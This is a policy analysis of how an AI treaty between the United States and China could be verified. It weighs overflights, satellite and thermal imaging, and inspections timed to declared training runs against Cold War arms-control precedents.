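Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for Open Skies flights over data centres. The closest work treats aerial pictures as something each country gathers for itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists remote sensing among ten ways to check compliance with an agreement, and suggests that a treaty could protect it from interference, as START did. It does not discuss who would fly, how often or with what cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions satellite images only as a "less robust" supplement to its six main methods. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies in the Arctic* (2021) comes closest to proposing a new use for the flights, suggesting that cooperative aerial observation could help with environmental problems in the far north.

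The Open Skies Treaty's terms would have covered data centres. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, members could fly over any part of the United States, including industrial sites. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Making a Better Open Skies Treaty* (2021) notes that the treaty was not tied to the verification of any other agreement. An AI version would not need to be tied to a limit on training either. But China never joined the treaty, so Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate a new agreement. Whether that would be worth the effort depends on how much aircraft could add to existing satellite images.

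### What satellites already show

A large data centre is hard to disguise because its machines need so much cooling. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes in its *Methodology* how it finds and measures AI sites using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its analysts look for a very large building with cooling equipment with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation close by. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that a resolution of 50 centimetres is enough to identify these features, although the small fans on some cooling units show up clearly only at 30 centimetres or better. The Open Skies Treaty also limited cameras to 30 centimetres, so in daylight and clear weather a treaty aircraft would produce images about as detailed as the satellite images anyone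 can buy.

Satellite images are especially useful for tracking construction. In April 2025 the developer of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists judges that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

It is harder to establish when a building starts operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* follows a Texas campus of eight buildings from the first land clearing in May 2024. Two of the buildings looked complete in March 2026, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the buildings already in use. In April the chips' owner, Oracle, said 200 megawatts were running, which matched only the first two buildings. Epoch AI eventually settled on late May as the start date for the two that had looked complete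 in March. It had no such clues for the last two buildings, so it assumed they would take as long as the earlier ones and estimated 1 November.

### Counting fans to estimate power

Satellite images can also give a rough figure for a site's power. Epoch AI's method has four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure their fans.
2. Convert these into a cooling capacity, using the published specifications of hundreds of products.
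3. Divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting, which leaves the power of the computing equipment.
4. Multiply by a factor of usually 1.2 to 1.4 to get the peak power of the whole site.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, within 1% of the figure implied by a permit.

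Most estimates are less accurate. Where Epoch AI could compare the model with other evidence, its results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but the analysts had tuned the model on some of the same data. Another analysis suggests that an estimate of computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If that error also applied to the example site, an observer who estimated 1 gigawatt could be fairly confident only that the truth was between 0.7 and 1.4 gigawatts. That is enough power for about 290,000 to 560,000 accelerators at 2.5 kilowatts each.

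A wrong guess about the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, and one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because they do not readily show the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Epoch AI has since shown that images can at least give a useful estimate of a site's power capacity. Epoch's analysts still have to infer the type of chip unless the company discloses it, and they assume that a site holds whatever its owner was buying about three months earlier.

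This method also works better in the United States than in China. American developers must file permits, many of which are online, and listed companies talk to investors. In China, the substation is often inside a building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger, but the database is mostly American. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (plausible range 30% to 79%). An American government relying on public sources would therefore gain more from overflights than a Chinese one.

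### Heat seen from orbit

A site's fans show how much power it could use, and its heat gives some idea of how much it is using. Chips do no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity they draw turns into heat, which the cooling system has to carry outdoors. When the example site draws 1 gigawatt, it gives off close to 1 gigawatt of heat.

Even free satellite data can show a data centre's heat. HAQAST (2025), a NASA air quality research team, found that a data centre in Atlanta was visibly warmer than its surroundings in images from Landsat 8. The satellite's heat sensor has a resolution of about 100 metres, so a whole building may cover only a few pixels.

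Commercial images are now much sharper. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of 3.5 metres, in March 2026. Customers can order images of any place on Earth, and the sample in UP42's catalogue *SatVu* shows a data centre in Abilene. SatVu advertises in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that such images show when a site starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and which cooling units and substations are carrying a load.

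These are a seller's claims, and the published evidence is a few pictures. SatVu's *First light, real insight* describes one that showed a Cuban oil refinery running again two days before the government announced the restart. The supply of such images is also unreliable. The company's previous satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*.

Thermal images can't show what the machines are computing. When the data company SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over the Abilene campus, it called the warm cooling equipment "definitive evidence of live AI workloads". But the images showed only that the equipment was giving off heat. The conclusion that the heat came from AI depended on knowing who had built the site and which chips were inside. Bitcoin mines also give off heat, and one of SatVu's best-known images, which the company released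 to demonstrate its monitoring of data centres, shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu 2025).

A thermal camera also could not pick up the once-a-second rhythm that can make training recognisable in power meter readings. At the example site, an extra 250 megawatts for half a second would release 125 megajoules. That would warm 1,000 tonnes of water by only 0.03 °C, and the cooling loops of a site this size probably hold more, so the rhythm would disappear before the heat reached the fans.

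### What an aircraft would add

The clearest technical gain would be sharper infrared images. The Open Skies Treaty allowed a resolution of 50 centimetres, which would put 49 pixels in the area that the HotSat-2 satellite records as one. A fan on an air-cooled chiller is often about a metre across, which is too small to make out in the satellite's images, but images taken from an aircraft might show which fans were blowing out warm air. An observer could then estimate how much of the cooling equipment was in use and, from that, the site's load.

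The estimate would still be rough. A fan that speeds up moves more heat without necessarily getting warmer, and its speed is hard to measure with a camera. Cooling towers shed much of their heat by evaporating water, so they are cooler than their load would suggest. The weather affects both readings. A simple trial could measure these errors by flying a thermal camera over a cooperative data centre at several loads and comparing the estimates with its electricity meter. No such comparison seems to have been published.

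Aircraft could also fly under some clouds, and at times the observer chose. An agreement could allow several passes over the same site on one day, which Open Skies did not. Infrared works at night, so a flight in the early morning and another in the afternoon could show whether the load followed customers' working hours.

The other advantage is that, as with Open Skies, both governments could accept the pictures as genuine. That would matter in a dispute over whether an undeclared site existed or a supposedly empty hall was running. It would matter much less in a dispute over training, because the two sides could agree on what the pictures showed and still disagree about what the machines were doing.

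### One flight in ninety days

The example site's training run lasts 2,160 hours. An aircraft in the area for three hours would observe about 0.14% of it. Under the Open Skies rules, the aircraft would make a single pass, perhaps a minute long.

The host would also know the aircraft was coming, and the Open Skies rules would give it a day's notice of the route. If it had said the site was serving customers while secretly training a model there, it would not need to do anything, since both activities produce heat. It would have to act only if it had declared the site idle or unfinished. The operator could then save a copy of the partly trained model, shut down for 30 hours and resume, which would lengthen the run by about 1.4%.

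A satellite could make this trick risky. If thermal images showed that the site was hot the previous week and cooled just before the aircraft arrived, the observer would have good reason to ask why. The flight would then be useful mainly for provoking a reaction that another sensor could record.

More flights would help a little. The largest Open Skies quota, 42 flights a year, allows about ten in 90 days. If the example site appeared equally hot on all ten, at different hours, the observer could conclude that its load was fairly steady, which would fit either training or a large batch of inference. The flights could not confirm the size of the run. If the estimate of the site's power were off by a factor of 1.4, that error by itself would put a run reported as 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3 × 10²⁷, and the observer would still have to guess the utilisation.

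### Which announcements a flight could check

Aerial pictures are most useful when a site is new, because construction takes a year or more and nobody can hide a gigawatt campus for the day of a flight. If a government declared the site, satellites could usually confirm its location, approximate power and construction progress. An aircraft could settle doubts about the type of cooling or check whether the first hall was operating.

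Undeclared sites are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists warns that analysts may not recognise even a large data centre unless they already know where to look. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could hide one by building it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water. It could also spread the machines over several smaller buildings. A right to fly anywhere would let observers look more closely at a suspicious site, but they would usually need information from another source to suspect it.

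A flight could catch the start of a training run in a newly built hall, which would be warming up for the first time. At a site already in use, the operator might move its machines from inference to training, and the heat would barely change. An observer who saw a hot site on the announced date would therefore learn only that the announcement could be true. A cold site would be more informative, because it would rule out a run using all 400,000 accelerators at that moment, although such a run might have crashed or paused.

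When a training run ends, the operator will probably give the machines other work within hours or days, because they are too expensive to leave idle for long. Observers would have to fly over during that gap to see any difference, and even then they could not tell the end of a run from a long repair.

Neither a camera nor an infrared scanner on an overflight could confirm a developer's announcement that a model is finished. A model is a file, and nothing outside the building changes when the developer decides it is ready. Further training may also have taken place at another site.

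### What the host would give away

An operator might reasonably object to a rival photographing its cooling equipment, since the number and arrangement of the units reveal engineering choices that took time and money to work out. Pictures taken during construction can reveal more. The Federation of American Scientists notes that before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

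Competitors can already buy most of this information. A single recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model of the industry that draws on satellite images. Expansion plans are largely public too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives the current and planned capacity of OpenAI's American sites alongside dated pictures. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* reports that a Texas developer claimed to have finished its initial phase of construction, when a satellite tracker showed that it had yet to start on its first buildings.

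Spare capacity is more sensitive. An observer could estimate how much of a site was idle by comparing the cooling equipment installed with the amount in use. A competitor would want to know that before setting prices, and an investor before buying shares. SatVu already offers this kind of information, and Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* names hedge funds, traders and commodities analysts as the market for it. Infrared at 50 centimetres would improve the estimate, so spare capacity is the main commercial secret that an overflight would put at greater risk. The host could ask for a coarser resolution, but at 3.5 metres the aircraft would lose its technical advantage over the satellite.

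Even sharper aerial photographs would not show which company uses a data centre or how much of it that company rents. Epoch AI often cannot establish these facts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

The armed forces may raise the more serious objection. An aircraft on its way to a data centre photographs whatever else lies under its route, and a detailed heat map of transformers and cooling units could help someone plan an attack on the campus. American commanders raised similar worries about Russia's Open Skies flights. The Stimson Center quotes Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command, as calling the treaty a "critical component" of Russian intelligence collection against the United States.

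One solution would be to let the crew switch on the sensors only over declared sites, with the host's officials on board to check compliance. This would protect nearby bases but give up the right to look for undeclared data centres, which is the best reason to have the flights. A compromise might allow a few flights a year over other places and let the host cover sensitive equipment beforehand, though a large cooling plant would be difficult to cover without shutting it down.

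### When companies stop selling pictures

People can buy satellite images only as long as companies keep selling them, and in 2026 some withheld them. During the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, the Californian company Planet Labs delayed its images of the Middle East by 14 days, then told customers on 4 April that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked every satellite imagery provider to do the same.

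The restrictions seemed to be easing by July, when SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet Labs was restoring its Middle East images. But in November the New York Times reported new pressure on companies to withhold high-resolution pictures of conflict zones, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that officials feared Iran would use the images to target American bases. The companies complied with the government, which is also their main customer. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

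Allies can lose access to satellite images too. In March 2025, the American company Maxar restored Ukraine's access to its images after a temporary block (Kovalenko, 2025, *Maxar відновила доступ до супутникових знімків для України*).

None of these restrictions concerned AI, but a government that feared attacks on its data centres could make the same argument for hiding them. Researchers would then need other sources. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post documented damage to American bases during the Iran war. Its reporters found 128 images published by Iranian media and checked 109 of them against free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Sentinel-2's ten-metre resolution is enough to see land being cleared or a roof going on, but far too coarse to count fans.

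If commercial companies stopped selling such pictures, the main losers would be countries without reconnaissance satellites, independent researchers and any neutral body checking an agreement. A guaranteed right to fly over would be valuable to them even if the aircraft's pictures were no better than a satellite's. Planet Labs could cut off its customers with an email, whereas the United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the Open Skies Treaty. A host could still refuse an individual flight on safety grounds, as Russia did during its 2019 exercise. An agreement could make such refusals less damaging by also requiring each government to allow the sale of commercial images of declared data centres, which would cost far less than maintaining a fleet of aircraft.

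## Cold War cases of watching a declared event

Aerial photographs can show whether a data centre exists, but they show little about what its machines are doing on a given day. For a visit, the host would announce a training run and invite the observer to come while it is under way. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar arrangements for army exercises, nuclear explosions and the output of two missile factories, although each suspected the other's visitors of spying.

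### Observers at army exercises

A large exercise looks much like preparation for an attack, because both begin with thousands of troops leaving their barracks. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada and 33 European states promised one another 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was voluntary, and in the Soviet Union the promise covered only a strip of territory 250 kilometres deep.

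The same 35 states agreed to much stricter terms in September 1986. These terms, set out in the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, took effect in 1987 and covered the Soviet Union as far as the Urals. They later became part of the Vienna Document. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019) describes the version that 57 states adopted in 2011.

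| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Notice required from | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Observers invited from | Voluntary | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |

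The Stockholm and Vienna rules set lower thresholds for parachute drops and landings from the sea.

A Stockholm notice had to give the purpose of the exercise, its area and dates, the number of troops, tanks, guns and helicopters, and a short description of each phase. Every November, each state also sent the others a calendar of the exercises it planned for the following year. It could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar had listed it, or one with more than 75,000 unless it had told the others about it a year before that calendar.

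Each state could send two observers. The host drove them around, briefed them every day with maps, showed them the main combat units and, where possible, let them talk to commanders and soldiers. The observers could use their own binoculars if the host had approved them. The host could keep observers away from restricted sites, but it had to let them stay from the moment the exercise reached the threshold for observers until it fell below that threshold.

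A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request, even if it disputed the reasons. Four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, using their own cameras. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year. In August 1987 American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk, the first such inspection on Soviet soil.

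### How states stayed below the threshold

The Stockholm threshold applied to troops taking part in a single exercise under a single command, so a government could run several smaller exercises at the same time and declare each separately. NATO officials complained that Russia deliberately kept its exercises slightly below 13,000 troops. According to Shakirov, they also said Russia had not held one above that level since 1991. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for the Zapad exercise of 2017, but Western governments believed the real number, including related exercises elsewhere, was several times higher.

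States could also avoid observers by holding surprise drills. If the troops had no warning, the host only had to notify other states when the drill began, and it did not have to invite observers if the drill ended within 72 hours. Western officials thought Russia's many snap checks broke the spirit of the document, though the checks complied with its wording. In 2012 a committee of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly was considering a resolution calling for lower thresholds, according to the assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). But changing the document required consensus, and in 2016 Russia declined to support a new version.

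The rules worked least well during crises, when governments most needed them. In 2014 states made 19 verification visits to Ukraine and five to Russia, but armed men stopped an international team from entering Crimea. In 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine, Russia refused to explain their activities but accepted a Swiss inspection in the border regions of Voronezh and Belgorod. Early in 2022 Russia stopped receiving inspectors, citing COVID-19, and then launched its full-scale invasion. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Hernández, 2023) reports that Russia also withheld its military data for 2023, arguing that the figures would reach Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which had stopped meeting some of their own obligations.

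Russia has not formally left. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that its delegation said it was not renouncing the document, and the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) still has a chapter on compliance with it. But a revival looks distant. In December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks, said that talks with the West on conventional arms were not viable until the causes of the present crisis were addressed, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026). The next day she questioned whether the OSCE should have a role in any future arrangement, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

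### Three inspections or seven

The first attempt to arrange visits for nuclear tests concerned unannounced explosions. In 1962 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish the seismic waves of an underground explosion from those of an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

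Daley points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, rather than anything in seismology. Moscow also saw every visit as an opportunity for espionage. If a year produced 70 ambiguous tremors and the inspectors chose among them at random, a single secret test would have had a 4% chance of drawing an inspection under the Soviet offer and a 10% chance under the American one. Good intelligence about where to look would have mattered more than the four extra visits.

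Opponents of a ban also argued that a state could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The surrounding rock is not in direct contact with the bomb, so the waves it sends out are much weaker. American scientists confirmed this in 1966, when they tested a small bomb in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome and found that the signal was about 70 times weaker. It was much less clear whether a state could dig a big enough cavity in secret and keep the radioactive gases from leaking out. Opponents assumed that it could, while supporters stressed how many things might go wrong.

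The two governments never agreed on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and both countries continued testing underground. A compromise on five visits might not have saved the wider ban, because there were other obstacles, including how the inspections would work. The Soviet Union later accepted inspections of military exercises in the 1986 Stockholm Document, with a limit of three a year.

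### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan and Nevada

Once underground tests were legal, the dispute moved from whether an explosion had happened to how big it was. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to verify the limit.

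The strength of a seismic wave at a distant station depends on the rock it has passed through as well as on the bomb. The rock beneath the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada tests made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit and that distant seismometers were too inaccurate to check compliance, although earlier administrations had considered them good enough.

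Scientists outside the US government tried to reduce the uncertainty. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site. American seismologists had the first instruments running in Kazakhstan that July. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests the year before, so the stations had no Soviet explosions to record. But they could measure background noise and how well the local rock carried waves from earthquakes and other sources, which would help in interpreting any later test.

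When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet Union protected itself by requiring the Americans to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The stations could therefore improve estimates made elsewhere, but they could not measure the tests that were the reason for installing them.

To calibrate their instruments, the scientists needed explosions of known size, which they could produce with ordinary explosives. The Black Rock Desert wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment* records one such blast, of ten tons of TNT, beneath the Nevada desert on 29 April 1988. The project showed that Moscow would let Americans run monitoring equipment close to its most secret test site, though the project could not bind either government.

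### Each side measures the other's bomb

The two governments then tried a more direct method. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats break their deadlock over the 1974 treaty. They decided to compare measurement methods on two real nuclear explosions, one in each country, with both sides working on site.

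The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to the White House statement of that day (Reagan Library, 1988), the aim was to agree on effective verification of the treaty. The second followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave in the rock close to the bomb:

1. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it.
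2. A recorder on the surface sends rapid pulses down the cable and times their echoes from the far end.
3. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it. As the wave spreads, it crushes more of the cable, and the echoes return sooner.
4. The echo times show how fast the shock wave is moving. Together with the properties of the rock, this gives the energy of the explosion.

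The American government expected the result to be within about 30% of the true yield. Some seismologists replied that distant stations could do as well once they were calibrated for the Soviet site. The experiment could help settle this argument too, because a close measurement of a Soviet explosion could also be used to calibrate those stations.

Measuring an explosion up close gave the host more to protect, even though the visitors never saw the bomb itself. The cable recorded the shock wave in the rock, from which a rival could work out the total energy but very little about the bomb's construction. However, a nuclear explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, and the cable might pick up details of the pulse's timing that would reveal something about the design. The two sides therefore agreed on equipment that kept the pulse out of the recordings. Under the rules that followed,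 the visitors also brought two sets of instruments, so that the host could examine one while the other took the measurements.

After the second explosion, the White House, the method's sponsor, said that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and that Moscow should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The final agreement, a new protocol signed in June 1990, was broader. It allowed measurements in the rock for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and also gave the observer access to seismic stations in the host's country. The treaty entered into force that December.

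By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, in October 1990, so American teams could never use their new rights at a Soviet explosion. The experiment ended a long argument about verification and rescued the treaty, but events soon made the treaty largely irrelevant.

### At the factory gate

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors living beside one of the other's missile factories. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty Americans spent thirteen years at Votkinsk, in Russia, watching every truck that left the plant. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile the treaty banned.

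American inspectors were at Votkinsk because the plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked similar. Inspectors at the gate could stop any vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20, measure its load and look inside. They could also X-ray missiles sealed in their launch canisters and have a few canisters opened each year.

The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but had no right to enter the production halls. The Soviet Union could therefore keep secret how it built its missiles, how many workers it needed and what else the factory made. The scanner also covered only part of each missile, which was enough to tell the two types apart.

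The two sides clashed even over this limited inspection. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the scanner should operate, Soviet officials moved missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The two sides settled the dispute and inspections continued. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I until 2009.

A permanent watch on a factory gate avoids some of the problems of the exercise rules, because the host cannot wait for the inspectors to leave and has no numerical threshold to stay below. But it covers only one factory, so if the Soviet Union had secretly assembled SS-20s elsewhere, the inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen them.

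*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear arms. But an earlier system, which focused on the nuclear facilities that governments had declared, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections, and governments then gave inspectors much stronger powers to look for hidden sites.

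### Who does the inspecting

At Votkinsk and Semipalatinsk, each country sent its own people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured how common this was in an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, 47% of the mechanisms relied on an international body, because a large group of countries can't easily organise inspections of one another.

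The international bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report continuously, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by individual states did. All ten clauses banning interference with satellites and other national technical means were in two-country treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment.

If it followed these precedents, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would probably use American and Chinese inspectors and protect each side's satellites. A continuous feed of power data would match the precedents less closely, because international bodies have done most of the similar remote monitoring. But the counts describe what governments wrote into treaties, not which arrangements caught cheating. The analysis also came out of a two-day research event, and a few organisations, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency, could account for much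 of the pattern.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international body for AI that would monitor continuously and make visits when something looks wrong. They want unusual readings to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have seldom been willing to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. In a two-country agreement, the observer would have less reason to hold back, but an automatic trigger could still make a request to inspect look less like an accusation.

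### Does a training run have a comparable sign?

In every arrangement that worked, the observer could measure something closely tied to what it feared. The troops and tanks in an exercise were the same forces that could attack. The shock wave from a bomb depended on its yield, which the treaty limited. An SS-20 was too big to leave Votkinsk unnoticed. In 1963, by contrast, the seismic signals were ambiguous, and governments could not agree on how many visits would make up for that.

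Daley considers a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event. It needs chips, power and coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. That makes it far easier to observe than a small group of researchers improving an algorithm. But the evidence is less specific than a shock wave from an explosion, because the same machines may be serving customers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a related comparison with chemical weapons, noting that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same GPU cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

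The example site's energy record puts the number of operations in a run within a factor of about 1.3 of the middle estimate, roughly the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. But a data centre's operator can change the utilisation or the number format at any time during the run, whereas the host of a nuclear test could not change the properties of the rock once the cable was in place.

Even an exact count of operations would be an imperfect guide to the danger. A 150-kiloton bomb was as destructive in 1990 as in 1974, but the same amount of computing produces a more capable model as training methods improve. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new capabilities without another training run if it is allowed to do more reasoning when it answers. He therefore treats training compute as a useful near-term warning sign that an agreement would have to revise as the technology changed.

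A data centre also has no equivalent of the Votkinsk gate. Inspectors at the entrance could count the racks of accelerators going in, to help check the number the host had declared, but they could not watch for the finished model coming out. A model with 5 trillion adjustable numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 10 terabytes, so it would fit on one hard disk or could be sent out over the network.

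The 1988 explosions suggest a way to narrow some of these gaps. The two governments could train a model of known size together, on chips that both had examined, and compare what each side's instruments recorded. Daley recommends similar joint tests to establish what each monitoring method detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Scientists spent two decades developing the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. AI chips change so quickly that joint tests would have to produce useful results much sooner, and both sides would need to repeat them on each new generation.

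## Visits timed to a declared training run

Visitors can open a rack, follow a cable or put a seal on a disk, which power meters and aircraft cannot do. A host could invite them for the training of a new model, the event that worries the observer most. Researchers have published several designs for inspecting AI data centres, but most send inspectors to check a site regardless of what it is running.

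### Designs for inspecting AI data centres

In the design by Scher and Thiergart, each country lists its AI data centres and the chips inside them. Inspectors then look for a random sample of the listed chips, check them for tampering and review the site's security. They leave cameras facing the racks, and both sides watch the doors so that no chips can leave unnoticed. The design came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. In its March 2026 *Summary* of the work, MIRI likens these visits to the START inspections and argues that they could begin almost immediately with current technology.

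*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives inspectors a smaller role. Operators would declare what their chips have done, and computers that both sides trust would check the declarations. Inspectors would visit mainly to confirm that the chips are where they should be and that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise want both sides to examine the hardware together and then monitor it continuously. They think states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort.

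Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a plan that comes closer to monitoring individual runs. Companies would notify their own government before each frontier run and might eventually need its approval. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and regulators might inspect the chips for tampering and check their findings against the reports. An international agency would later hold trial audits and inspections of its own. The inspections would still be of data centres rather than individual runs.

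Only one of these designs puts foreign inspectors on site because a particular run is about to start. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must first let inspectors read all the code and data under supervision. The American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. Inspectors may not take away any data or storage devices.

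The example site would pass the lower threshold after 25 seconds and the upper one after 42 minutes, so the draft would forbid its 90-day run. A visit meant only to confirm a notification would not need the ban or the veto, but it could use the draft's supervised reading and its rule against removing data.

The other designs are meant to enforce limits, so it makes sense that they don't time inspections to training runs. An inspector who came only for announced runs would miss the unannounced ones. Timing matters more to an observer checking what the host has announced, because some of the evidence exists only at the start of a run, during it or at its end.

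### Before the run

The visitors would arrive a few days before the start date in the notification and begin by counting racks. The example site would have about 5,600 if each held 72 accelerators, and a small team could count them all and open a random sample. Suppose the operator had secretly moved 20,000 accelerators, 5% of the total, to another site and left empty racks in their place. If the team opened 60 racks at random, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

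Identifying the chips is harder. The MIRI draft requires a register of every chip's type and serial number, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state could get around ordinary serial numbers. They would prefer chips that prove their identity with a secret key, though today's chips may not protect the key well enough. Visitors could instead ask the operator to run a standard calculation on a few racks, and time it. That would show that the chips were at least as fast as declared, but an operator who wanted to understate the site's computing power could slow them down during the test.

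Visitors could next inspect the cables between halls. A training run that fills several halls needs very fast connections between them, whereas inference needs fast links only within small groups of chips. If the host had declared that one hall would serve customers throughout the run, visitors could check that only slow cables connected it to the others. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of about 128 chips with fast links inside and slow ones outside. Cameras and inspections could verify this arrangement without anyone reading the code. It would hamper some legitimate work, such as generating video, and better methods of training over slow links could make it ineffective.

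The visitors would also install or calibrate the meters and witness the reference recordings that a signature monitor needs. The host has reason to fear that a meter could contain a hidden transmitter, and the observer that the host could tamper with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends simple, openly published designs. The host would scan every device, take a few apart and keep them all off the internet. The observer would house the devices in cases that reveal tampering and regularly inspect some of them.

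A new model normally starts as random numbers, which a computer generates from a short value called a seed. Scher and Thiergart suggest making this starting point provably random, so that a developer cannot pass off one long run as several short ones. The visitors could supply the seed themselves, but only on the first day of the run. The operator could not have begun training from those numbers any earlier, and a later check of the first stretch of training would show whether the operator had used them. This would not help with a run that continued training an existing model.

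A visit would let the observer count the site's racks, see how they were connected and read the meters. The observer would still have to rely on the host's statements about the run's planned length and size, and about the code the machines would run after the visit.

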